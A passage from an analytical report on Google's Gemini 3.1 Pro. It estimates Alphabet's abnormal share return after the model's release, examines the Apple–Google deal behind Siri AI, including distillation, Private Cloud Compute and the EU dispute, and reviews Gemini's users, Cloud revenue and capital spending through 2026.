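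abnormal return = R − β · M.

A full study would also include the share's average daily return. Alphabet's shares rose 65% in 2025, an average of about 0.2% a day, which is too small to change the result.

This calculation assumes a beta of 1.21, Google Finance's figure from September 2026, though Alphabet's beta in February may have been somewhat different. For the usual variation, AlphaQuery's *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL)* gives a volatility of 24.3% a year up to 19 February. Dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a standard deviation of 1.53% a day.

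Part of that daily variation comes from the market. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a volatility of 12.0% a year, according to AlphaQuery's *State Street SPDR S&P 500 ETF Trust (SPY)*, or 0.76% a day. Removing the market's part leaves

√(1.53² − (1.21 × 0.76)²) ≈ 1.23,

so Alphabet's own news and other influences typically moved the shares by about 1.2% a day. This is an approximation, because the two volatility figures cover slightly different periods.

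On 20 February the S&P 500 rose 47.62 points to 6,909.51, a return of 0.69%. The abnormal return was therefore

4.01% − 1.21 × 0.69% ≈ 3.2%.

US stocks fell on Thursday 19 February, but the size of the fall hardly affects the result for that day. The table shows the result for a flat market and for a 1% fall, which would have been a fairly bad day.

| Day | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Abnormal return | In standard deviations |
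|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February, with a flat market | −0.16% | 0% | −0.2% | −0.1 |
| 19 February, with a market fall of 1% | −0.16% | −1% | +1.1% | +0.9 |
| 20 February | +4.01% | +0.69% | +3.2% | +2.6 |

The shares' movement on Thursday was ordinary in either case, but Friday's was unusual. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a movement of 2.6 standard deviations in either direction would occur by chance about once in a hundred trading days, or two or three times a year. Large movements in real share prices are more common than that, so the evidence for a special cause is good but not overwhelming.

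The choice of beta makes little difference. With a beta of 0.8, the abnormal return on Friday would be 3.5%, and with 1.5 it would be 3.0%. Using the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which rose 0.9%, with a beta of 1 gives 3.1%. Alphabet is a large part of both indexes, so its own rise lifted them a little, and the calculation subtracts slightly too much.

### How much of it was the model?

Alphabet's abnormal return of 3.2% on Friday was worth about $116 billion in market value. The calculation does not separate the effect of Gemini 3.1 Pro from those of the partnerships, the chip report and anything else that affected Alphabet more than the market that day.

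Alphabet's gain also includes the effect of anything that lifted big internet companies as a group. At 11:05 on Friday, when Alphabet was up 3.7%, Amazon was up 2.9% and Meta 2.7%, according to *Stock Market Update*. Neither company had an obvious reason to gain from a better Google model, and Amazon competes with Google in cloud services. Briefing.com attributed Amazon's rise to the tariff ruling, which makes sense because Amazon sells so many imported goods. Meta and Alphabet may have benefited less directly, because many of their advertisers sell imported goods too.

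Alphabet gained only about 0.9 percentage points more than the average of Amazon and Meta, a difference of about $33 billion. Its shares typically move more than that on their own in a day. The comparison is rough because it uses only two companies and mid-morning prices, but it suggests that most of the abnormal return had a cause common to all three companies.

The delay also counts against the model as an explanation. Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro and its ARC-AGI-2 score on Thursday, and Artificial Analysis put the model first on its Intelligence Index that day. If investors had thought the news was worth $100 billion, they would have had a strong incentive to buy before others did. Yet fewer class A shares changed hands on Thursday than on any earlier day in February, and after investors had all night to consider the news, the shares opened only 0.5% higher on Friday.

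Investors sometimes react slowly, particularly when they have to work out how a technical product will affect profits, so researchers often add up abnormal returns over two or more days. The two-day total would be 3.0%, or 1.7 standard deviations, if the market was flat on Thursday, and 3.6%, or 2.1 standard deviations, if it fell 0.5%. A longer window allows for a delayed reaction, but it weakens the evidence because ordinary variation is larger over two days, and it still includes the tariff ruling.

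This does not show that investors considered the model worthless. A share price changes when news differs from what investors expected, and they may have expected Google to improve its models every few months. They had also seen some of the improvement a week earlier, in the updated Deep Think. The shares rose after that announcement on 12 February, according to Newsquawk's *Google (GOOGL) updated Gemini 3 deep think* (2026), but closed 0.6% lower.

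The tariff ruling probably contributed more to Friday's rise than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The model may have had some effect, but the prices are not good evidence of one.

### The rest of 2026

Alphabet's shares had lost the gain by 5 March, when they closed at $300.88, below their price on the day of Gemini 3.1 Pro's release. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 that day, ending Gemini's sole lead on the Intelligence Index, but the shares fell only 0.7%, well within their normal range.

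Alphabet's shares reached a low of $273.50 on 30 March, 12% below their price at the end of February. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell 8% over the same period, according to Convex's *S&P 500 ETF (SPY) in 2026*. Given Alphabet's beta of 1.21, the market's decline would explain about three-quarters of the fall in its shares.

Alphabet's shares ended April at $384.80, according to Convex's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2026*, up 34% from the end of March. The S&P 500 fund gained about 11% over the same month, so the market explains little of the rise. The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro is also an unlikely cause, because the model was two months old by then and lost its share of first place on the Intelligence Index on 23 April.

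On 29 June Alphabet replaced Verizon in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, and its shares rose almost 5%. XTB's *Alphabet joins the DJIA and gains over 4%* (2026) called joining the index the main catalyst for the rise. Barchart considered the change mostly symbolic and gave more weight to a rebound after recent losses and easing tension between the United States and Iran.

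Class C shares rose from about $273 to a peak of $404.44 some time after the beginning of May, then lost about half of that gain. They were at $334.98 on 23 September, when Google Finance listed Alphabet's value as $4.11 trillion. Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's newest Pro model throughout this period.

Another rally in 2026 again coincided with both new Gemini models and a court decision. TIKR's *Alphabet Stock Rallies As Tech Giant Drops New Gemini AI Models* credited the models, a ruling that Google would not have to sell its advertising exchange, and praise from the chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, was lukewarm about the new model, which he said "seems to keep Google in the race".

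By 20 November the shares had fallen to $265.29, 12% below their close on the day Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Alphabet's value had fallen to $3.26 trillion. On 30 November, after Google had released the Gemini 4 models, the shares rose about 7%, much more than on 20 February. *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026), on the German site FinanzNachrichten, attributed the rise to Google's progress against its AI rivals.

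## The agreement with Apple

On 12 January 2026, five weeks before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google and Apple announced a "multi-year collaboration" in a joint statement (Google, 2026). Apple had until then relied mainly on its own AI models. The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which run the Apple Intelligence features on Apple's devices, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Those features included a more personalized version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which Apple had delayed in early 2025 and now promised for 2026.

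Apple said it had chosen Google "after careful evaluation" because Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for its models. John Gruber, in Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership With Google*, read this as an accidental admission that Apple Foundation Models had lacked a foundation. Apple had a lot to lose from a poor choice, so its decision is good evidence that Google's models were among the best at the time. But Apple didn't publish its criteria or name the other candidates. It also needed a partner that would help it build its own models and accept its privacy rules, so a company whose models scored slightly better on tests could have been a worse fit.

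Apple is very unlikely to have chosen Google because of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out 38 days after the agreement. Gemini 3 Pro is a more likely reason, but Bloomberg reported in early November 2025, about two weeks before that model launched, that the companies were close to a deal. Apple may have tried an unreleased version of Gemini 3, or it may have based its decision largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

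### The reported price

Bloomberg also reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Neither company has confirmed these figures. Apple declined to discuss the terms with CNBC in January, and in July InfoQ (2026) still listed them as undisclosed. No better estimate seems to have appeared since.

If Bloomberg's figure of $1 billion is right, the fee is small for Alphabet, whose market value rose by about forty times as much on the day of the announcement. But Google may earn more from Apple than the fee. Apple wrote in its paper on the new models that it had trained them on Google's TPUs and that one of them runs in Google's data centres. It isn't clear whether the fee covers this computing.

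### Five models

Apple presented the results at its developers' conference on 8 June, in Apple's *WWDC26* (2026). It called the new assistant Siri AI. The models behind it are the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, and there are five of them:

| Model | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Everyday text and image tasks; 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | Expressive voices, dictation; 20 billion parameters, 1 to 4 billion in use at a time |
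| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Most requests that are too hard for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and agent tasks |

Apple gave no parameter counts for the three server models, so outsiders can't check whether one of them is the 1.2-trillion-parameter model Bloomberg described. AFM 3 Cloud Pro would be the most likely match.

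A program called the System Orchestrator chooses the model for each request, based on how complex the request is and how much personal information it involves. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, described the program to reporters after the June presentation, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. The orchestrator can search an index of the user's own content, use what is on the screen and carry out actions in apps. For current events it relies on Apple's World Knowledge Service, which the company had been building for several years.

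This is Apple's equivalent of a harness, and it probably accounts for much of the difference between the old Siri and the new one. Mike Rockwell, who leads the Siri team, said that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Even with a better model, the old Siri would have been unable to do many of the things the new one can.

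### A 20-billion-parameter model on a phone

AFM 3 Core Advanced is unusually large for a model that runs on a phone. A phone normally has to hold all of a model's parameters in its working memory, which it also needs for everything else it is doing. Apple had trained its 2025 device model to work with only 2 bits per parameter, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). With the same compression, the new model would need

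20 billion × 2 bits = 40 billion bits = 5 gigabytes.

The 1 to 4 billion parameters the model uses at a time would need only 0.25 to 1 gigabyte. Apple has not published how much it compressed the new model, so the true figures may differ.

A standard mixture-of-experts design, like that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, doesn't solve this problem, because the selected experts can change with every token, so every expert has to stay in working memory. A phone has plenty of room in its flash storage, where it keeps photos and apps, but flash is much slower than working memory. Suppose a phone can read 2 gigabytes per second from flash and needs half a gigabyte of new experts for each token. Loading them would take a quarter of a second per token, or 25 seconds for an answer of 100 tokens.

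Apple's model instead makes one choice for many tokens:

1. The full model stays in flash storage.
2. A small network reads the user's request and selects a set of experts.
3. The phone loads those experts into working memory, where they join a large group of "shared experts" that are always active.
4. Together they form an ordinary small model, which writes the answer.
5. During the answer, the model reselects its experts from time to time and loads any that are missing.

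In the invented example, loading the experts once would take a quarter of a second for the whole answer. This approach is somewhat less flexible, because experts that suit the request as a whole may not be the best ones for every token. Apple also fixes the number of active parameters for each feature, with 1 billion for its new voices and dictation.

The method, called Instruction-Following Pruning, seems to be Apple's own. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* pointed out that Apple's researchers submitted a paper on it in January 2025, a year before the agreement with Google.

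### How distillation works

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told the same group of reporters that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, then "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors described this as distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its usual form, distillation has five steps:

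1. The developer collects many prompts like those the finished model will receive.
2. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them.
3. The developer removes answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. The other model, called the student, trains on the remaining answers by learning to predict each of their tokens.
5. The developer tests the student, adds prompts of the kinds it handles badly, and repeats the process.

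In the fourth step, the student gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = −Σ ln p(teacher's token),

summed over all the tokens in the teacher's answer. A token to which the student gave a probability of 20% adds 1.61 to the loss. If the probability rises to 80%, the token adds only 0.22. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new prompts much as the teacher would.

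A developer with deeper access to the teacher can also use the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. If the teacher gives Canberra 97% and Sydney 2% as the capital of Australia, the student learns both the right answer and which wrong answer is most likely. Subramanya's word "outputs" could refer to either method.

Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model's behaviour without copying its parameters. The student can have a different design, and it runs without the teacher after training. It may learn the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills.

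Apple has not named the Gemini models it used as teachers. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been one of them, since it was Google's newest Pro model for almost four months before the June presentation, but there is no direct evidence that it was.

### Does Siri run on Gemini?

Press accounts of the June announcement differed sharply. An AFP report in Gulf News, *Apple bets on AI again*, described Apple as outsourcing key iPhone features to Google. AppleInsider, which is usually sympathetic to Apple, called the result "pure Apple technology and code". Lovejoy (2026) took a position between the two in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*.

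The dispute began with remarks by Federighi, which Miller (2026), in *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, reported the same afternoon. Federighi said that Apple used none of the code from the Gemini app and did not use Google Search as its source of knowledge. The main statements from the companies are narrower than the headlines:

| Who | Wording | Models concerned |
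|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google, January | "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" | The new generation as a whole |
| Apple's paper | "custom-built in collaboration with Google" | All five |
| Federighi | "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers" | All five |
| Subramanya | "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models" | The four built for Apple's chips |
| Subramanya | Quality "similar to Gemini frontier models" | AFM 3 Cloud Pro |

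These statements can all be true. Apple does not send Siri's requests to the Gemini that Google's customers use. It runs separate models that Google helped make, at least by supplying outputs for training. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) probably has the most accurate short description of those four models: Apple used Gemini in training the models that power Siri AI.

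AFM 3 Cloud also uses a revised version of the design of Apple's 2025 server model. AppleInsider still overstated its case, since Apple itself credits Google with helping to build all five models.

The origin of AFM 3 Cloud Pro is less certain. Subramanya's description of the training covered only the other four models. Federighi ruled out the models that Google offers to its customers, but not a version of Gemini that Google had adapted for Apple alone. Apple wrote that all its models "shared a common initial foundation", but did not explain where that foundation came from. NVIDIA described the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google". These statements are consistent with AFM 3 Cloud Pro being either a modified Gemini or an Apple model that learned from Gemini.

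Federighi also said that Apple doesn't use the infrastructure through which Google serves models to its customers. He was probably referring to Google's system for running Gemini, since AFM 3 Cloud Pro does run in Google's cloud, on machines that Apple rents and whose software it controls. Siri should therefore keep working if Google's Gemini service fails, though it could lose its ability to handle the hardest requests if the data centres that host AFM 3 Cloud Pro fail.

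### Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres

Apple has run its larger models on a system called Private Cloud Compute since 2024. Its purpose is to process a request on a server without letting anyone, including Apple, see or keep the user's data. Apple sets five requirements for it:

- **Stateless computation:** the server uses the data only to answer the request and then deletes it.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical barriers protect the data, so that users don't have to rely on company policy.
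- **No privileged runtime access:** not even Apple's engineers have a way to look inside a running server.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't single out one person's requests and send them to a compromised server.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Before an iPhone sends anything, the server has to prove what software it is running. The server's hardware signs a digital fingerprint of the software, a process called attestation. If Apple has approved that software, the phone encrypts the request so that only the approved server can read it. The server decrypts the request inside a trusted execution environment, which ABI Research describes as a hardware-based area where all the computation takes place. It then sends the answer back to the phone encrypted.

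Until June 2026, Apple ran the system only in its own data centres, on chips it had designed. It then extended the system to Google's cloud so that AFM 3 Cloud Pro could use Nvidia's latest chips. The system is harder to secure there because Google owns the buildings and machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the added protections. Nvidia's and Intel's chips isolate the data while processing it, and Google contributes its Titan security chip. Apple keeps a permanent, tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system. For the most sensitive components, hardware from at least two independent suppliers must verify the software, so a single compromised supplier could not approve a tampered version.

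Apple promised to publish the software and to give researchers access to live servers through its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security flaws. These measures make the privacy claims much easier to test. But Apple planned to introduce the full protections gradually over the summer preview, and a revised security guide was due only later in the year. According to InfoQ, Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's, and the amount and location of the capacity in Google's cloud are not public.

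### Apple's preference tests

Apple had human graders compare answers from the new models with answers from their predecessors. The last two columns below follow from Apple's figures.

| Comparison | New preferred | Old preferred | Neither | New model's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
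| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

When graders had a preference on text, they chose the new server model about seven times as often as the old one, and Apple found similar gains across languages. The on-device model improved less.

AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved on AFM 3 Cloud by a further 10% or so in overall satisfaction with text answers. This figure is relative, and Apple did not give the starting point. If graders had been satisfied with 70% of AFM 3 Cloud's answers, they would have been satisfied with about 77% of Pro's.

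These results show that Apple's models improved, but not how they compare with other companies' models. The graders worked for Apple and compared the models only with Apple's own older systems. A model could greatly outperform a weak predecessor and still be well behind Gemini, Claude or GPT. Apple also tested models that were still in development and did not report how many prompts it used.

The comparison also can't isolate Google's contribution. Between 2025 and 2026, Apple changed the design of its server model, trained on a much larger scale and expanded its reinforcement learning, in addition to using Gemini's outputs. To measure Gemini's effect, Apple would have to train the same model without those outputs and compare the two.

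Apple promised a technical report with updated evaluations and benchmarks "later this summer". The DeepLearning.AI article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* noted that Apple had not yet published any benchmark results. Apple does not seem to have released the technical report by early December.

### Release and reviews

Siri AI reached the public on 14 September with iOS 27, the new iPhone software. Apple (2026) released it as a beta in English and planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October. There was no date for a finished version, according to BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date*. Siri AI has daily usage limits for people who don't subscribe to Apple's iCloud+, as TechSpot's *Apple iOS 27 brings long-awaited Siri AI overhaul* reported in June. On 13 October, Apple announced that two older Apple TV models would get the assistant too.

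The early reviews were mostly favourable, although they cover test versions from the summer. Gizmodo's *One Month With Siri AI*, based on a month of daily use, called it "a quiet game-changer". Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* found it smarter and faster than the old Siri, though "practical but plain". In Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, it found an electric car's efficiency results in an old article and compared them with another car's without a mistake, but it often had trouble with follow-up questions. A columnist at MacStories wrote of its "(many) current flaws".

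*I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (Bhutani, 2026) tested Siri AI against Google's assistant and judged it imperfect but "off to a solid start". Two days with a first beta is too little to rank the two. Together, the reviews are good evidence of a large improvement over the old Siri, which was a low bar, but they give little reason to think Apple had overtaken Google.

### Blocked on iPhones in the European Union

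People in the European Union can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset, but not on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open some functions to competitors. Apple argued that it would have to give any company's assistant deep access to private data and control over other apps, without adequate protection. It proposed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could use the same functions safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

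The European Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's alone" and that Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. In August the Commission published a Q&A page that also contradicted Apple's account, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026).

Apple and the Commission both say that Apple wanted to release Siri AI before giving rivals equivalent access, and that the Commission would not allow rivals' access to be delayed. The law permits Siri AI on a condition that Apple was unwilling or unable to meet in time. Whether Apple could have met it safely is a technical question that can't be settled from either side's public statements.

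Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the matter in a call on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. Stanciuc (2026) reported the call under the headline *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*. However, *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (Holt, 2026) reported that Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones in the EU when iOS 27 came out, and that Apple had yet to resolve its problems in China.

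In a July paper, Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank in Brussels, argued that Apple's compliance with the DMA would determine whether authorities need to investigate its partnership with Google for reducing competition in AI services. If rival assistants get the same access to the iPhone as Siri, Google's role behind Siri matters less, because users can choose another company's assistant. Apple has already made room for competitors in its tools for app developers, which will accept models including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

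## Gemini's users, revenue and costs

Alphabet reported its results for the last quarter of 2025 on 4 February 2026, fifteen days before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The quarter included the first six weeks after Gemini 3's release. Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. Google's models were processing more than 10 billion tokens a minute for customers with direct API access. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells business software, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $70 billion a year.

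Alphabet planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, about twice the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025. Analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026).

### What the figures measure

A monthly active user is normally anyone who uses a product at least once in a month, so someone who asks Gemini one question counts the same as someone who works with it all day. The number of monthly active users also doesn't show how many people pay. The Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio, for instance, was offering more than 500 million consumers an 18-month free trial of Gemini products.

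The 750 million figure also excludes most of the people who see Gemini's output in Search. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results, already had over 2 billion monthly users in July 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 q2 earnings transcript* (2025).

Token volume measures how much text and other material the models process, and is a poor guide to revenue. Ten billion tokens a minute is about 5,300 trillion a year. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower list prices, that volume would bring in about $1 billion if it were all cached input, $10.5 billion if all new input and $63 billion if all output. Alphabet didn't disclose the mix, and cheaper models processed many of the tokens. Volume can rise because models reason at greater length or a few large customers expand. The figure excludes Google's own use of its models in the Gemini app and in Search.

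The $70.8 billion Cloud figure is a run rate, the latest quarter's revenue of $17.7 billion multiplied by four. It includes revenue from storage, cybersecurity and the Workspace office programs. Cloud also rents chips to other leading AI developers, so it can earn money from Gemini's competitors.

### How Google earns money from Gemini

Google sells AI plans to consumers through its Google One subscriptions. Alphabet reports this revenue in a category that also includes YouTube subscriptions and Pixel phones, and the whole category took in $13.6 billion in the quarter. Alphabet had 325 million paid subscriptions in total, but it didn't say how many were for AI.

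Businesses buy Gemini through Google Cloud. By February, Google had sold more than 8 million Gemini Enterprise seats (licences for individual employees) to over 2,800 companies. API customers pay by the token. Alphabet said revenue from products built on its generative AI models had grown by nearly 400% in a year, but it did not give the amount.

Search advertising is by far the largest business that Gemini might affect, with $63.1 billion in revenue that quarter. Gemini can increase this revenue if AI answers lead people to search more, or if the model matches ads to long questions that Google previously struggled to sell ads for. It can also reduce the revenue, because a person who gets a full answer may not click on an ad. In February, Google was only beginning to test ads in AI Mode.

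Search revenue grew by 17% in that quarter, but its growth had started accelerating in the third quarter of 2025, before Gemini 3 came out, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026). Google did not add Gemini 3 to AI Overviews until late January, after the quarter had ended. When growth reached 19% in the next quarter, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said it was "not due to a single driver", in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). He cited retail, finance and health advertising, hundreds of product changes and favourable exchange rates, as well as AI.

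To isolate Gemini's effect on advertising revenue, Google would have to withhold the AI features from a random group of users and compare the revenue from that group with the revenue from users who have the features. Google is well placed to run such a test, but it did not give investors figures from one.

### Comparing Gemini with ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025, while Google's 750 million were monthly users. The gap in weekly users was probably much larger than the difference between these figures. If half of Gemini's monthly users came every week and the other half only once a month, the app would have about 460 million users in an average week.

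Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google says Gemini tops 750 million monthly users* cites an estimate of about 810 million monthly users for ChatGPT and close to 500 million for Meta AI. The ChatGPT estimate is probably too low, because a monthly count includes everyone who used the product in any week of the month and should be well above the weekly count.

Revenue is even harder to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic make money mainly by selling access to AI models, but Alphabet does not publish a total for Gemini. Google Cloud's total revenue is a poor substitute because it includes databases and office software and excludes any revenue Gemini adds to Search.

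Menlo Ventures estimated that Google ranked third among business customers in late 2025, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, though the estimate is disputed. Alphabet said in February that more than 120,000 enterprises used Gemini, including 95% of the 20 largest companies that sell software as an online service. Both claims can be true, because a company can buy from all three suppliers and Alphabet counts each company regardless of how much it spends.

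The best evidence on Gemini's share of chatbot use comes from the measurement firm Comscore. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports Comscore's estimates for Gemini and ChatGPT among seven AI assistants in the United States. The last row is the remainder for the other five.

| Share of US prompts | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 50% |
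| Gemini | 17% | 30% |
| Five other assistants | 13% | 20% |

This is a large shift in five months, measured in prompts rather than app opens. ChatGPT may still have received more prompts in June than in January, since half of June's total would exceed 70% of January's if the total grew by more than 40%. Comscore didn't disclose the size of its panels or its margins of error, and the data cover only one country.

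### From February to October

| Quarter | Gemini app, monthly users | Tokens a minute through the API | Cloud revenue | Cloud growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 650 million | 7 billion | $15.2 billion | 34% |
| October–December 2025 | over 750 million | over 10 billion | $17.7 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | not given | over 16 billion | $20.0 billion | 63% |
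| April–June 2026 | 950 million | about 22 billion | $24.8 billion | 82% |
| July–September 2026 | over 1 billion | nearly 32 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |

Alphabet announced the user and token figures with its quarterly results, usually about a month after each quarter ended. In April, it gave no user figure for the Gemini app. Pichai (2026) instead reported in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that consumer AI plans had had their strongest quarter ever, mainly because people were adopting the app.

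The app's daily users tripled in the year to July, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, though he did not give the number. Monthly users roughly doubled over the same period, from 450 million to 950 million. The share of monthly users who opened the app on a given day therefore rose by about 40%, which is better evidence of growing use than the monthly total.

Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, but not all of the growth came from AI models. In March 2026 Google completed its purchase of the security company Wiz, whose revenue now counts towards Cloud's. By the third quarter, Cloud was also selling complete systems built on Google's TPU chips for customers' own data centres, and AlphaSense lists these sales as a meaningful contributor to growth.

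According to MarketBeat, Pichai told analysts in April that a shortage of computing capacity had held back Google Cloud's sales. When capacity is short, quarterly revenue depends heavily on how fast Google can add computers, so it is a poor measure of how much customers like a particular model.

Search revenue growth, by contrast, slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, below the 15% that analysts had expected (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Some investors feared that AI was hurting the search business. Yet the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, and Schindler said that most AI Mode queries were additional searches.

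He named exchange rates as the largest cause of the slowdown, but they probably explain only part of it. Currency movements added about one percentage point to Alphabet's overall growth in the second quarter and nothing in the third, while Search growth slowed by five points. Google was only starting to show ads more widely in AI Mode, so many of the new searches may have earned little so far.

### Capital spending and negative cash flow

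In April, Alphabet raised its 2026 spending plan to between $180 billion and $190 billion to include Intersect, an energy and data-centre company it had bought. By October the range was $195 billion to $205 billion. The money pays for computers and buildings used to train new models, run Google's own products and serve Cloud customers. Alphabet doesn't publish how much of it is for Gemini.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending:

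| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $52.4 billion | $27.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $39.1 billion | $45.0 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |

The first two figures for April–June follow from Alphabet's totals for the twelve months to September. Rounding causes the small discrepancy in the first row.

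Alphabet remained very profitable, with operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, 30% more than a year earlier. Buying equipment reduces cash flow immediately but reduces profit gradually, because accountants spread the cost over the years the equipment is expected to last. If Alphabet buys servers for $6 billion and expects them to last six years, its cash flow falls by $6 billion when it pays, but its profit falls by only $1 billion a year. Much of the cost of the 2026 building boom will therefore reduce profits in later years.

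The third-quarter cash figure also includes a one-off $5.2 billion payment for a 2018 European Commission fine. Without it, free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion. Google had also been building up a stock of TPU systems to sell, which used cash before bringing in revenue.

Alphabet's free cash flow will probably fall further in the last quarter of 2026. The company has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its plan, according to a calculation in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Even if operations brought in as much cash as in the record quarter at the end of 2025, free cash flow would be between about −$11 billion and −$21 billion.

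Alphabet can afford this for some time. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, and at the end of September it held $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities. But its long-term debt had grown from $46.5 billion to $125.1 billion in nine months. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had also committed to $1.08 trillion of future payments, some due after 2031. AlphaSense notes that variable prices and volumes could reduce the final amount.

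Alphabet's models have become much cheaper to run but more expensive to develop. The company said it had cut the cost of serving a unit of Gemini's output by 78% during 2025. Its shared AI research costs, which cover more than Gemini, were $7.7 billion in the third quarter, up 71% from a year earlier, Rijo reported.

### Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro or distribution?

The number of users grew fastest before Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were released. The Gemini app gained 200 million monthly users between the July and October 2025 results. It gained another 100 million by February 2026, with Gemini 3 available for most of that time, and 200 million over the following two quarters. Growth did not visibly accelerate after either release, but these totals can't show whether the app would have grown more slowly without the new models.

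Distribution is a better explanation for much of the growth. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use Search, Android phones or the Chrome browser, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade most people to visit a new site or install an app. IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars* attributes Gemini's gains on ChatGPT to this kind of integration but doesn't measure the effect. Google also spent more advertising the app. Alphabet's sales and marketing costs rose by 23% in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of marketing for Gemini and Search.

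Google already had Search, Android and Chrome in 2023 and 2024, when Gemini was struggling, so distribution can't be the whole explanation. People also had to find the product good enough to come back to, and the rise in daily use suggests that more did. Gemini 3 may have contributed. In February, Pichai reported significantly higher engagement per user since its launch, but gave no figure.

The case for Gemini 3 is stronger in Cloud. In February and April, Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, named Gemini 3 among the models that customers wanted. AI solutions, the part of Cloud that includes Gemini, contributed the most to Cloud's growth in the first quarter of 2026. However, Ashkenazi has an interest in praising Alphabet's products, and by "Gemini 3" she may have meant the whole family, including 3.1 Pro.

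Gemini 3.1 Pro is unlikely to have caused much of that quarter's growth in Cloud revenue. It was available for only 41 of the quarter's 90 days, as a preview, and at the same token prices as Gemini 3 Pro. Large companies also often take months to adopt a new model.

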